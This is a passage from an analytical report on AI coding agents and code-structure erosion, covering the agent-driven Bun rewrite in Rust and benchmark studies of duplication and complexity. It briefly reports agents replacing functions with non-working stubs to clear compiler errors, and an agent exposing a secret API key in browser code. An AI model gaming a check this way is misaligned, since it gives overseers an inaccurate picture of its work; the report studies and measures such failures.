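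*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the best-documented large rewrite by agents. Bun runs JavaScript programs, installs packages and does many related jobs, and it has more than 22 million monthly downloads. Sumner created it in the programming language Zig. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite. Anthropic makes that model, bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs Sumner.

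Bun kept having memory bugs, such as using memory after freeing it. Zig programmers must write most clean-up code themselves, whereas Rust does much of the clean-up automatically and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to port it to Rust. He did it in 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 agent workflows and up to 64 agents at a time. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig.

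### How Sumner checked the port

Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other agents traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the first agent's reasoning.

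The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflows divided among the agents. Some agents cleared errors by replacing functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. The reward view would predict this when the stated goal is to make code compile. Sumner had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

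The final check was Bun's test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being changed, and it makes almost 1.4 million checks on Linux. Sumner merged the port once the suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. He had also read a lot of the code himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side.

### What the port kept, and what went wrong

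Sumner kept the architecture because he wanted the Rust code to look like a direct translation, so that his team could still maintain it. He planned to make it more idiomatic later.

Sumner did make one large structural change when he split the Rust code into about 100 separately compiled packages, called crates, to make compilation faster. The Zig code had compiled as a single unit. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, and the old code had many such dependencies, which caused what Sumner calls the trickiest class of compiler error. He needed one workflow to decide where the code should go and another to move it. These dependencies had caused no trouble in Zig but made the rewrite harder, so how hard a rewrite is depends partly on the structure of the code it replaces.

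The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used a formula. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit. It also exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had translated from Zig.

Faithful translation also left the Rust code less safe than it could have been. Rust code can turn off some of the compiler's checks inside blocks marked `unsafe`. A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which the team generated with AI, counted 13,365 such blocks and estimated that about 9,300 uses could become safe code. It lists the port from Zig as one of the three main reasons for the unsafe blocks, and it also found functions marked safe that were not.

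Even so, the result seems good. Sumner reported that in one test, 2,000 builds in a row used 6,745 MB of memory in the old version and 609 MB in the new one. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, put the port into production, and Willison found evidence that the copy of Claude Code on his computer ran on it. The team released it as *Bun 1.4* on 20 August.

### What the port says about the cost of repair

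Sumner ordered this rewrite and controlled it closely, so it is not a case of drift. The rewrite shows that agents can replace half a million lines at a known price when they have a working original to copy. At 31 cents a line, $15,000 would pay for just under 50,000 lines, if the cost grows in proportion to length. But a faithful copy of the shop's code would still have two price formatters and a query in the wrong layer. A rewrite that also corrects the structure may have quite a different price. In *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written*, AkitaOnRails (2026) notes that Sumner could have restructured the Zig code aggressively instead, and that nobody knows which approach would have been cheaper.

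In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names three requirements for repeating the rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. A team that has let agents write unread code for a year may lack both the engineer and the test suite.

Some repairs should still be about as mechanical as the port. An agent can move direct queries into the repository layer one by one, and a conformance check can list the ones that remain. Deciding what to do with an order marked both `shipped` and cancelled is less mechanical, because no original version shows the right answer.

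### Tests and contracts as the lasting asset

When deleting an implementation, Fowler would keep the specification of its behaviour, the tests that any version must pass, its contracts with neighbouring components, and a record of which specification produced which version. He says these are enough to regenerate a working system.

Bun is a good case for examining this view because few projects have as many tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig project, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. He overstates the lack of review, since Sumner read part of the port and agents reviewed all of it. Testing a port is also easier, because the tests only have to check that the new program behaves like the old one. But the regressions show that Bun's tests still missed some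 differences.

The Bun team evidently did not think the test suite was enough. Before the release, it had Claude continuously compare the new version's outputs with those of the last Zig version and of Node.js, a rival program. The old implementation was therefore still serving as a specification, which would have been impossible if the team had kept only Fowler's four things.

To explain why a written contract is not enough, Ayende cites Hyrum's Law in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*. The law says that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, such as its speed or the order of items in its output, whatever its contract promises. He adds that old code, unlike its replacement, has survived review and production use. Similarly, Fowler writes in *The Implementation Remembers* that mature systems contain lessons nobody wrote down, in the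 form of validations, retries and timeouts. An agent that regenerates such a system from its specification will lose any lessons missing from both the specification and the tests.

### Designs that were wrong from the start

A first design is often a guess. Yegge, quoted by Willison in December 2024, says that teams used to live with their choice of database or authentication "almost forever", and that language models make such choices easier to explore and reverse. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison (2026) after the Bun port, calls Rust "expendable" and thinks Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. In *Spike first build second*, kjetiljd recommends building a quick version to learn from, then starting again with a better design, much as syntaqlite's developer did.

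This is a good reason to be willing to replace an old design deliberately, but drift isn't deliberate replacement. The agent put a query in the customer page without any decision to stop using repositories across the shop. That page now works differently from the others, so the shop has neither the old design nor a better one. If direct queries turn out to be a good idea, the team can change the rule and convert every page, which also takes less work with agents.

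### Stored data and security boundaries

Agents can regenerate code from a specification, but not data such as the record of a customer's cancellation. Fowler partly accepts this, saying that no team can regenerate a shared data format in isolation because every component that uses it would have to change as well.

His contracts cover data that several components share, but a database used by only one component causes the same problem. Suppose the shop regenerates its order service every week from a specification that allows customers to cancel orders. One week's version records cancellations in `status`, and the next week's uses `is_cancelled`. Both pass tests that start with an empty database, but the second will treat last week's cancelled orders as active unless somebody converts the stored rows or makes the schema part of the specification. Successive versions of a component share its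 data, so the data model needs as much protection as an interface between two teams. Bun's port offers little evidence on this, because Sumner describes no customer records that it had to convert.

Some layers also protect users. Suppose the shop's repositories check that logged-in customers request only their own orders. The customer page skips this check because it queries the database directly, so anyone who changes the customer number in the page's address can read somebody else's orders. The page's test still passes because it requests only the right customer's orders.

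A test that logs in as one customer and requests another's orders would catch this fault without inspecting the code. But if 30 pages show orders, and visitors can be customers, staff or not logged in, there are 90 combinations to test, and each new page adds three. If every page has to get orders through the repositories, a reviewer can read the permission check in one place and use a conformance check to confirm that no other code accesses the database.

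Ordinary tests help even less with Ayende's example, in which an agent asked to make an application secure puts a secret API key in code sent to the browser. Every feature works as before, but any visitor can read the key.

StrongDM takes this risk with software that manages user permissions, which surprised Willison when he saw a demonstration. To compensate, it tests far more than most companies do. It built working imitations of Okta, Slack, Google Drive and other services so that it can run tests at high volume and simulate failures that would be dangerous to test on the real services. These tests should catch many permission faults, but only in the situations they cover.

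Someone must also be responsible for the faults that remain. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. Meeting a legal duty can also depend on the data model. If the shop has to delete a customer's personal data on request, and an agent has added a second email address field, code that clears only the first leaves the shop in breach, even though her account page shows that the address is gone.

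## Whether agents' code loses structure faster than people's code

If Belady and Lehman were right, any codebase loses structure unless somebody works to keep it, so we should expect agents' code to get worse over time. Whether it gets worse faster than people's code is harder to establish. A benchmark in which agents extend their own programs suggests that it does, by a wide margin, but a study of Java projects that adopted agents found no clear change in their architecture.

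### Agents that extend their own programs

Orlanski and colleagues built SlopCodeBench so that agents would have to build on their own earlier design decisions. Its 36 programming problems are divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it starts a fresh session with a new request and the program it has written so far.

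In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scattered Python-specific code through the tool has to rework it at the second request and again at the fifth. The requests describe only the program's required behavior, so the agent chooses the modules and functions itself, and it never sees the tests.

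The benchmark's main measure is complexity concentration. Orlanski and colleagues call it "structural erosion", but it involves no comparison with an intended architecture. It starts from a function's cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of places where the code branches. Each function *f* then gets a mass, which also depends on its number of lines of source code (SLOC):

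mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Complexity concentration is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

concentration = (Σ mass(f) over functions with CC(f) > 10) / (Σ mass(f) over all functions)

Suppose a later version of the shop's service has just three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `total` | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
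| `order_page` | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

Only `order_page` is above 10, so the concentration is 120 / 166, or 0.72. An agent then adds a feature that needs three more branches. If it puts them in `order_page`, adding 21 lines, that function's mass rises to 15 × 11 = 165 and the concentration rises to 0.78. If it writes a separate 25-line function instead, with a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, the concentration falls from 0.72 to 0.65.

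The cutoff at 10 makes the measure unstable for a single small program, though averages over hundreds of programs are steadier. For example, splitting the original `order_page` into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7 lowers the concentration from 0.72 to zero.

The other measure is verbosity:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts only once toward verbosity. A 200-line program with 30 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated lines, including 10 that are both, therefore has a verbosity of 60 / 200 = 0.30. The researchers wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the code uses only once.

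Complexity concentration rose in 77% of runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library call with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of using a helper function.

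Almost all the growth in verbosity came from duplication. The density of duplicated code rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by 0.3%. Duplication is closer to drift than complexity concentration is, because duplicated code within one program can be a parallel implementation.

Most of the programs in SlopCodeBench also failed some of the hidden tests, though, so the benchmark does not isolate drift in code that passes its tests. No agent solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. The core tests cover behaviour that the request states or shows. On those tests alone, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate with the standard prompt, at 67.3% of checkpoints.

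Complexity concentration also correlated only weakly with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.018) and cost (0.167). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502).

### Newer models

Newer releases are not consistently better among the 15 models in SlopCodeBench. Average complexity concentration fell across OpenAI's models, from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.64 for GPT-5.3 Codex, 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for GPT-5.5. It rose slightly across Anthropic's models, from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.75 for Opus 4.6 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7. The two companies' models ran in different harnesses, which may explain some of the gap between them but is unlikely to explain the opposite trends.

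GPT-5.5 is the newest OpenAI model in this comparison, and both companies have released stronger models since. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on similar work. Each of its 69 tasks is a series of 5 to 15 large requests, such as moving a Lua interpreter to the next version of the language, and the agent builds on its own code throughout. Opus 5.5 completed every step of a task in 18.5% of attempts, and there were 38 tasks that no model ever completed.

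That result shows that long chains of work remain hard for newer models, but it doesn't measure the structure of the code they write. Zeng and colleagues grade programs almost entirely on their behavior, to avoid penalizing correct solutions for how they are built. Their few checks of the source code enforce explicit rules, such as the required programming language.

### The same measures on human code

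For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied both measures to 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each repository's history, for a total of 13,667 commits.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average complexity concentration | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Runs or histories in which concentration rose | 77% | 53% |
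| Runs or histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Rise in concentration per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as human code, and its complexity was 2.0 times as concentrated. Human code also became more verbose in about two thirds of the repositories, which fits the view that agents' code erodes in the same way as people's, but faster.

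It is hard to say how much higher, because a step means something different for each group. For agents, it is one checkpoint, which adds a substantial feature, while for people it is the gap between two sampled commits, which could be a day or a year. The table therefore doesn't show that agents do five times as much damage per feature. The difference per hour would be far more than fivefold, since GPT-5.5 took an average of six minutes per checkpoint.

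The comparison is also biased against the agents. The researchers based some of their rules for detecting wasteful patterns on code that agents had written, so the rules catch these patterns better in agents' code than in people's. The human repositories were still being maintained, which excludes projects that people abandoned, perhaps because the code had become unmanageable. The standard prompt also told agents to implement a program that fully meets the specification and added, "That is all you need to do," an instruction few maintainers would give a colleague.

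A high verbosity score doesn't always mean drift, either. Hugging Face's `transformers` library scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it implements each family of models separately. If its maintainers want it that way, the duplicated code is part of the intended architecture.

### Asking for better code

The prompt makes a large difference to the level. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives on three of OpenAI's models. One, called anti-slop, told the agent to avoid overgrown functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults. The other, plan-first, told it to plan before coding and to refactor at the end. These are the averages over all checkpoints for the standard and anti-slop prompts:

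| Model | Concentration, standard | Concentration, anti-slop | Verbosity, standard | Verbosity, anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's code scored well below the human average of 0.34 for complexity concentration and close to the human average of 0.19 for verbosity. Much of the twofold gap between agents and people may therefore arise because agents aren't asked for tidy code, at least for the better models.

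But the code still got worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The one exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish with the anti-slop prompt. If GPT-5.5's complexity concentration rose steadily at that average rate, it would go from 0.21 to the human average in ten more checkpoints.

The wording of that prompt may partly explain the continued decline. From the second checkpoint on, it told the agent to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages repairs to older code. Plan-first asked for refactoring every time and did not stop the decline. However, its request to "refactor to ensure the code is high quality" is vaguer than one such as "merge functions that do the same job".

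The prompts also raised the price of a checkpoint by 12.1% on average. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5 passed every test at 18 checkpoints (9.2%) instead of 29 (14.8%). The study lists one run for each combination of model and prompt, so some of that difference could be chance.

### People and agents given the same requests

A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same work. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It arranges 963 pull requests (sets of changes that developers propose for a project) from six popular Python projects into 168 chains of 3 to 11. An agent works through a chain in order, building on its own earlier changes, and the researchers compare its code with what the human developers wrote for the same pull requests. The dataset is called SWE-STEPS in the preprint and SWE-STEP in the later conference version.

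The structural comparison covers only 15 chains, a small part of the dataset, and its main results are for three projects and three models: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Chat. The researchers used SonarQube, a commercial code analyzer, to measure technical debt and cognitive complexity, which is higher in code with many nested branches.

The agents tended to add more complexity than the human developers had. In the project haystack, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven pull requests, but the technical debt in its code jumped near the end, while the debt in the human code stayed close to zero. In moto, the complexity of its code rose steadily throughout the chain. The human code often became simpler over the same sequence of features, perhaps because the developers refactored as they went.

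These curves are based on very few chains, and it is not clear which ones. Shastry and colleagues say they used only chains of more than five pull requests. But haystack has seven pull requests in two chains, and every chain has at least three, so neither of its chains can have more than four.

The harness also ended work on a request as soon as the tests passed, so an agent had no chance to tidy up its code afterwards. The human code is the version that the project accepted, so the experiment compares an agent working alone with a team's normal process.

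Agents also solved fewer requests when they worked in sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66% of the pull requests when each started from the human developers' code, and 44% when it had to build on its own earlier code. The structure of that earlier code may not explain the whole difference. Gemini 3 Pro classified 45 of Sonnet's failures and attributed 20 to the agent working on an earlier request instead of the current one, which better-structured code would not have prevented.

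### Java projects before and after adopting agents

Larsen and Moghaddam studied real projects, where people still decide what to merge. They used instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and commits listing an agent as co-author to identify 74 open-source Java repositories that had begun to use coding agents. They compared these with 77 repositories of similar size, popularity and activity that showed no such signs when selected. They took monthly snapshots of each adopter over 13 months, from six months before adoption to six months after, and observed the other repositories over the same calendar periods.

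A tool called Arcan counted four architectural smells in each snapshot:

- cycles, in which packages or classes depend on each other in a circle
- packages that depend on less stable packages
- hubs, which have many dependencies in both directions
- "god components", which are oversized packages with too many responsibilities

Cycles dominate the totals, with an average of 333 compared with fewer than 10 of each other kind.

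The researchers used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of agents from ordinary erosion. If a project that adopts agents goes from 100 smells to 110 while similar projects without agents go from 100 to 108, the estimated effect of adopting agents is 10 − 8 = 2 smells.

The actual calculation has to deal with projects that adopted agents in different months. For repository *i* in month *t*, the model is

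log(yᵢₜ + 1) = αᵢ + γₜ + β · Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where *y* is the quantity of interest, α is the repository's usual level, γ is whatever affected all repositories that month, and ε is noise. *D* is 0 before adoption and 1 after it, so β is the effect of adopting agents. The researchers estimated α and γ only from snapshots without agents. They used these to predict what each adopter would have looked like without them, and averaged the differences between the real and predicted values.

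| | Estimated effect of adoption | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of smells | +1.1% | 0.82 |
| Lines of code | +12.8% | 0.003 |
| Smells per thousand lines | −6.7% | 0.004 |

It would be a mistake to read the last row as an improvement. Take a project with 100 smells in 50,000 lines, or 2.0 per thousand lines. If its smells grow by 1.1% and its code by 12.8%, it has about 101 smells in 56,400 lines, or 1.8 per thousand. The density has fallen, but the project has one more smell than before. (The fall in this example is about 10%. The study's 6.7% is smaller mainly because the model adds 1 to the density before taking the logarithm. Without that, the researchers estimate a fall of 13.0%.)

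The number of smells is the better guide, but the estimated effect on it is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −8% to +11%. For a project with 333 cycles, an 11% increase would mean 37 more in half a year, which would probably matter to its maintainers. The study therefore found no clear evidence of harm, but its results don't rule out an increase of that size.

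Still, the result counts against a large and rapid decline. If the new code had contained smells at the same rate as the old code, the number of smells should have grown by about 13%, just outside the interval. But the growth in code is also uncertain, with an interval from 4% to 22%.

There are other reasons to treat this result with caution. Six months is a short time for architecture to decay. The analysis excludes 29 of the original 180 repositories, many of them large projects on which Arcan ran out of memory. Projects may also modernize in other ways when they adopt agents, and the method can't separate the effects. Dependence on less stable packages, one of the four kinds of smell tested, rose by 5.8% with a p-value of 0.032, but correcting for the four tests raises the p-value to 0.128.

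The comparison covers projects with and without agents, so its results also reflect what maintainers rejected or repaired. It provides little evidence about new projects that agents design from the start, as in SlopCodeBench.

The type of tool may matter too. Larsen and Moghaddam cite a 2026 study by Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, which found that autonomous agents had larger effects on code quality than assistants built into an editor. In Larsen and Moghaddam's own data, smell density fell by 13.5% in projects that used Cursor, 5.1% with Claude Code and 4.0% with Copilot. This breakdown doesn't help much to test the 2026 finding, because the tools may simply have produced different amounts of new code.

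### Copied lines across the industry

In June 2026, GitClear and GitKraken published a much larger analysis, covering 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. GitClear sells code analytics, so it benefits from concern about code quality. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplicated blocks of five or more meaningful lines were up 81% from the period before AI. Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of refactoring and reuse, was down 70%. Calls to other functions in new commits had fallen by 35%, and changes to code more than a year old by 74% since 2023.

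These trends began before agents were in wide use. GitClear's *AI Research Background* says the share of moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in an analysis that ran to 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. Some of the increase in duplication slowed in the 2026 data, and GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev this was encouraging.

The 2026 analysis compares periods, and only a quarter of the commits in it were AI-assisted. Suppose AI caused the entire 81% rise in duplication, all commits were the same size and the other three quarters hadn't changed. Setting the old rate of duplication at 1, the rate *x* in the AI-assisted commits would have to satisfy

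0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × x = 1.81

which gives *x* = 4.24. AI-assisted commits would need more than four times as much duplication as commits used to have. This is possible if they are large or if many assisted commits went undetected, but people may also have changed how they work. GitClear's earlier research found that heavy AI users differed from other developers to begin with, so even a direct comparison of their commits would not isolate the effect of the tools.

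Duplication can rise by 81% in GitClear's data while the median verbosity of the human repositories in SlopCodeBench rises by just 0.002 after January 2024, because GitClear measures new changes, and Orlanski and colleagues measured everything in the codebase. For example, a team might add 5,000 lines to a codebase of 100,000 lines, 10% of them duplicated. If 18.1% of the new lines are duplicated, which is 81% more than before, the share in the whole codebase rises to only 10.4%.

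*State of Software 2026* (2026), from the consultancy Software Improvement Group, is consistent with GitClear's findings. It reports that AI-generated code scores lower on maintainability than human-written code, and that the gap widens as codebases grow. It also estimates that only 1.9% of the code enterprises run in production is AI-generated, so its data still includes few maturing codebases written mostly by agents.

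### How the results can all be true

A study of projects that adopted Cursor found that complexity rose by 41%. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that their result differs because the studies measured different things, and code can get worse on one measure while staying the same on another. Agents may write more complicated code inside modules and still respect the borders between them.

Duplication could even help keep the smell count down. The agent in the shop's second session wrote `currency_text` instead of importing `format_price`, so it added no dependency between the two files. An agent that always copies functions instead of importing them will never create a dependency cycle. None of the studies tested this, but the same habit could explain both GitClear's copied lines and the stable smell counts.

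The settings also differed. In SlopCodeBench, agents worked alone on new programs, and nobody reviewed the result. In the Java projects, they worked on mature code with an established structure to copy, and maintainers could reject a bad change. Agents might well do worse in the first setting even if the researchers had used the same measures in both.

None of these measures compares code with an intended design, so all of them would miss most of what went wrong in the shop's six sessions:

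| Change in the shop | Complexity concentration | Architectural smells | Copied and moved lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second price formatter | stays at zero, since both functions are simple | no new cycle | no lines in common |
| Query in the customer page | stays at zero | no new cycle | none |
| `is_cancelled` column | stays at zero | no new cycle | none |
| Merger of orders and invoices | stays at zero | no cycle | counts as moved code |

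The merger would count in the shop's favour in GitClear's data, because GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring. Ghimire and Damian compared commits with written rules, but they found too few new violations to tell whether agents or people cause more.

SWE-STEP has most of what a better comparison would need, because it pairs agents' code with people's code for the same requests. If the maintainers of those six projects wrote down which modules may depend on which, researchers could run a reflexion model on both versions after every pull request and count the dependencies that break those rules. They would still need a separate way to find duplicate functions and fields.

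## Whether agents fail to find existing code or find it and do not use it

When an agent duplicates a function, the finished code doesn't show whether the agent missed the original or read it and didn't use it. RepoReuse, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, records what each agent reads, and its results partly support both the limited-context view and the reward view.

### Five tasks in a row

RepoReuse has 75 chains of five programming tasks each, set in five open-source Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. In each task, the agent adds a file with three functions to the library. Every task starts a fresh session, but the agent's files from earlier tasks stay in the codebase, even if they failed their tests.

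GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks without human help. It followed calls through a library to collect a few related internal functions, then wrote a task, a reference solution that calls those functions, and tests based on what the reference solution returned. From the second task on, the reference solution also calls functions from earlier tasks. On average it calls 1.9 functions from the original library and 2.4 from earlier tasks.

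The task description never names the library's functions, so the agent has to find them. It does list the functions the agent wrote earlier, with their inputs, outputs and purpose, and encourages the agent to reuse them. Ma and colleagues deleted each library's own tests and version history, which could have revealed the answers.

They ran four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3) in two harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent, a model can only run shell commands, while OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching and editing. They ran the eight combinations on 3,000 tasks in total.

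### Scoring one task by hand

The existing functions that the reference solution calls are the task's targets. The benchmark scores targets from the original library separately from targets that the agent wrote itself, using two fractions:

recall = (targets the agent read during this task) / (all targets)

reuse rate = (targets the agent's new code calls) / (all targets)

Suppose the third task in a chain about the shop asks for a yearly statement for each customer, and the reference solution calls four existing functions:

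| Target | Who wrote it | Did the agent read it? | Does the new code call it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` | the shop | yes | yes |
| `format_price` | the shop | no | no |
| `order_line` | the agent, in task 1 | yes | no |
| `is_refunded` | the agent, in task 2 | yes | yes |

For the shop's functions, recall and reuse are both 1/2, because the agent never opened the file containing `format_price`. For the agent's own functions, recall is 2/2 but reuse is 1/2, because the agent read `order_line` and didn't use it.

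The benchmark then checks whether the agent reimplemented any of the targets it didn't call. A target counts as reimplemented if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target calls, excluding Python's built-in functions. If `order_line` calls `find`, `total`, `tax`, `format_date` and `format_price`, and the new code calls the first four but not `order_line`, the overlap is 4/5, which exactly meets the threshold. The chain then counts as duplicated from this task onward. The duplicated-chain rate is the share of chains with at least one reimplementation so far, so if 15 of the 75 chains had one by the third task, the rate would be 20%.

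This check is only a proxy for duplication. It skips any target that calls fewer than three functions. `format_price` calls two, `quantize` and `Decimal`, so the check would miss the second price formatter from the shop's session 2. It can also flag code that calls the same functions for a different purpose.

### What agents read and what they called

These are the averages over the eight combinations of model and harness:

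| | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own targets called | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Duplicated chains | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Agents read far less of the relevant library code as a chain of tasks went on, but they called almost as much of it. In the fifth task they called 61.2% of the library targets and read only 35.4%, so they called at least 25.8% without opening them in that session. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents picked up these calls from their own earlier code. For example, an agent in task 5 can read a file written in task 2 and copy its call to one of seaborn's sorting functions. Recall counts only what an agent reads during the current task, so lower recall doesn't mean that the agent lacks the information.

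The first task is more informative about why agents miss functions. Agents read 83.6% of the library targets and called 64.5%, so they read at least 19.1% without calling them. Since they left 35.5% uncalled in total, they had read more than half of the library functions they failed to use. This is hard to explain if agents miss functions only because they haven't seen them. The fifth task doesn't support the same conclusion, because agents left 64.6% of the targets unread and all of the missed functions could be among those.

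The gap between reading code and calling it is clearest for the agents' own functions. In every combination, agents read at least 98.9% of these functions, but by the fifth task they left 31% uncalled. A function counted as read even if the agent viewed only one line of it, but the task description also told the agent that each function existed and what it did.

Some of those functions didn't work, so an agent may have been right to avoid them. Qwen3.7-plus passed all the tests in only 28% to 30% of its tasks, and its failed files stayed in the codebase. Its reuse of its own functions fell by 23 to 24 percentage points between the second and fifth tasks. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash passed all the tests in 66% to 72% of its tasks, and its reuse fell by 10 to 13 points. The larger drop for Qwen3.7-plus could mean that agents avoid broken functions, or that the weaker model is worse at reuse.

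The choice of model made more difference than the choice of tools. Moving a model from one harness to the other changed its reuse of library code by 1 to 7 points, while the best and worst models in the same harness were 20 to 25 points apart. Neither harness has an index of the codebase, though, so these results are only weak evidence of what better search could do. None of the four models was the strongest available in September 2026.

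The rise in duplicated chains looks worse than it is. The rate can never fall, because a chain with one reimplementation counts as duplicated forever. If every task carried the same 13.8% risk as the first, independently of the others, the share of duplicated chains after five tasks would be

1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ ≈ 0.52

After five tasks, 50.8% of the codebases contained a reimplemented function. A constant risk per task is enough to produce that rate, so agents need not have become more prone to duplication as the chains of tasks went on. Pass rates barely changed over the same period.

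### Notes about earlier work

Ma and colleagues also varied what the agent was told about its earlier tasks. They ran all 75 chains three times, using only Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. From the second task on, the task description included either no notes about earlier work, the usual list of interfaces, or the full source code of the agent's earlier files. The files themselves were in the codebase every time.

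| Notes on earlier tasks | Own targets called | Library targets read | Duplicated chains after five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 89.3% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 35.1% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 94.7% |

The three runs were identical until the second task, so their differences in the first task indicate how much results vary by chance. The share of duplicated chains ranged from 17.3% to 22.7% there, and reuse of library code from 53.4% to 56.4%. The 38-point gap in reuse of the agent's own functions is much too large to be chance variation. Broken functions can't explain the gap either, because the agent passed about the same number of tests in all three runs.

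The result with the list supports the limited-context view. The list contains no code, only names, locations and descriptions, and it more than doubled reuse, which is roughly what that view predicts for memory that lasts between sessions. The run with full source code is evidence for the reward view, because the agent had every line of its earlier functions in the prompt and called them no more often than it did with no notes. If missing information were the whole problem, reuse in this run should have been at least as high as with the list.

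But only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions. Its introduction also stated that the repository already contained these modules, whereas the introduction to the source code gave the files' paths and stated that the same harness had submitted them earlier in the task. An agent might read that as a record of past work and not realise that it could import the files.

All three runs did include a general instruction about modules that the task description mentions, which was to "find and reuse them where it makes sense". So a general encouragement without a list got the agent to only 30%. The experiment tried three of the six combinations that would separate information from encouragement:

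| | No specific encouragement | Specific encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 30.0% | not tested |
| List of interfaces | not tested | 67.8% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | not tested |

If the full source code with encouragement also reached about 68%, the encouragement would probably account for most of the improvement, and the agent's habits would be the main problem. If the list without encouragement reached 68%, a short description of the existing code would be enough. Testing each untested combination would take another 375 tasks.

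Even with the list, reuse of the agent's own functions fell from 82.9% in the second task to 58.9% in the fifth. The agent also opened fewer files per task with the list than with no notes (13.5 versus 27.7) and called fewer of the library targets (50.5% versus 58.9%). It seems to have relied on the list and looked around less, so it reused fewer of the functions that the list didn't cover. An instruction file that names half of a team's shared helpers could likewise make an agent less likely to reuse the other half, though nobody tested that here.

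Ma and colleagues label their paper a work in progress, and they plan to add more repositories and models.

### Functions that are awkward to reuse

An agent can also find a function it plans to reuse, then discover that it doesn't fit. In the fourth task of one seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote `center_within_groups`, a function that subtracts each group's average from its values. The fifth task required summaries of these centred values. The agent read the whole function, then rewrote the grouping and centring in a 262-line file. The reference solution called the existing function and took 68 lines, and both solutions passed all ten tests.

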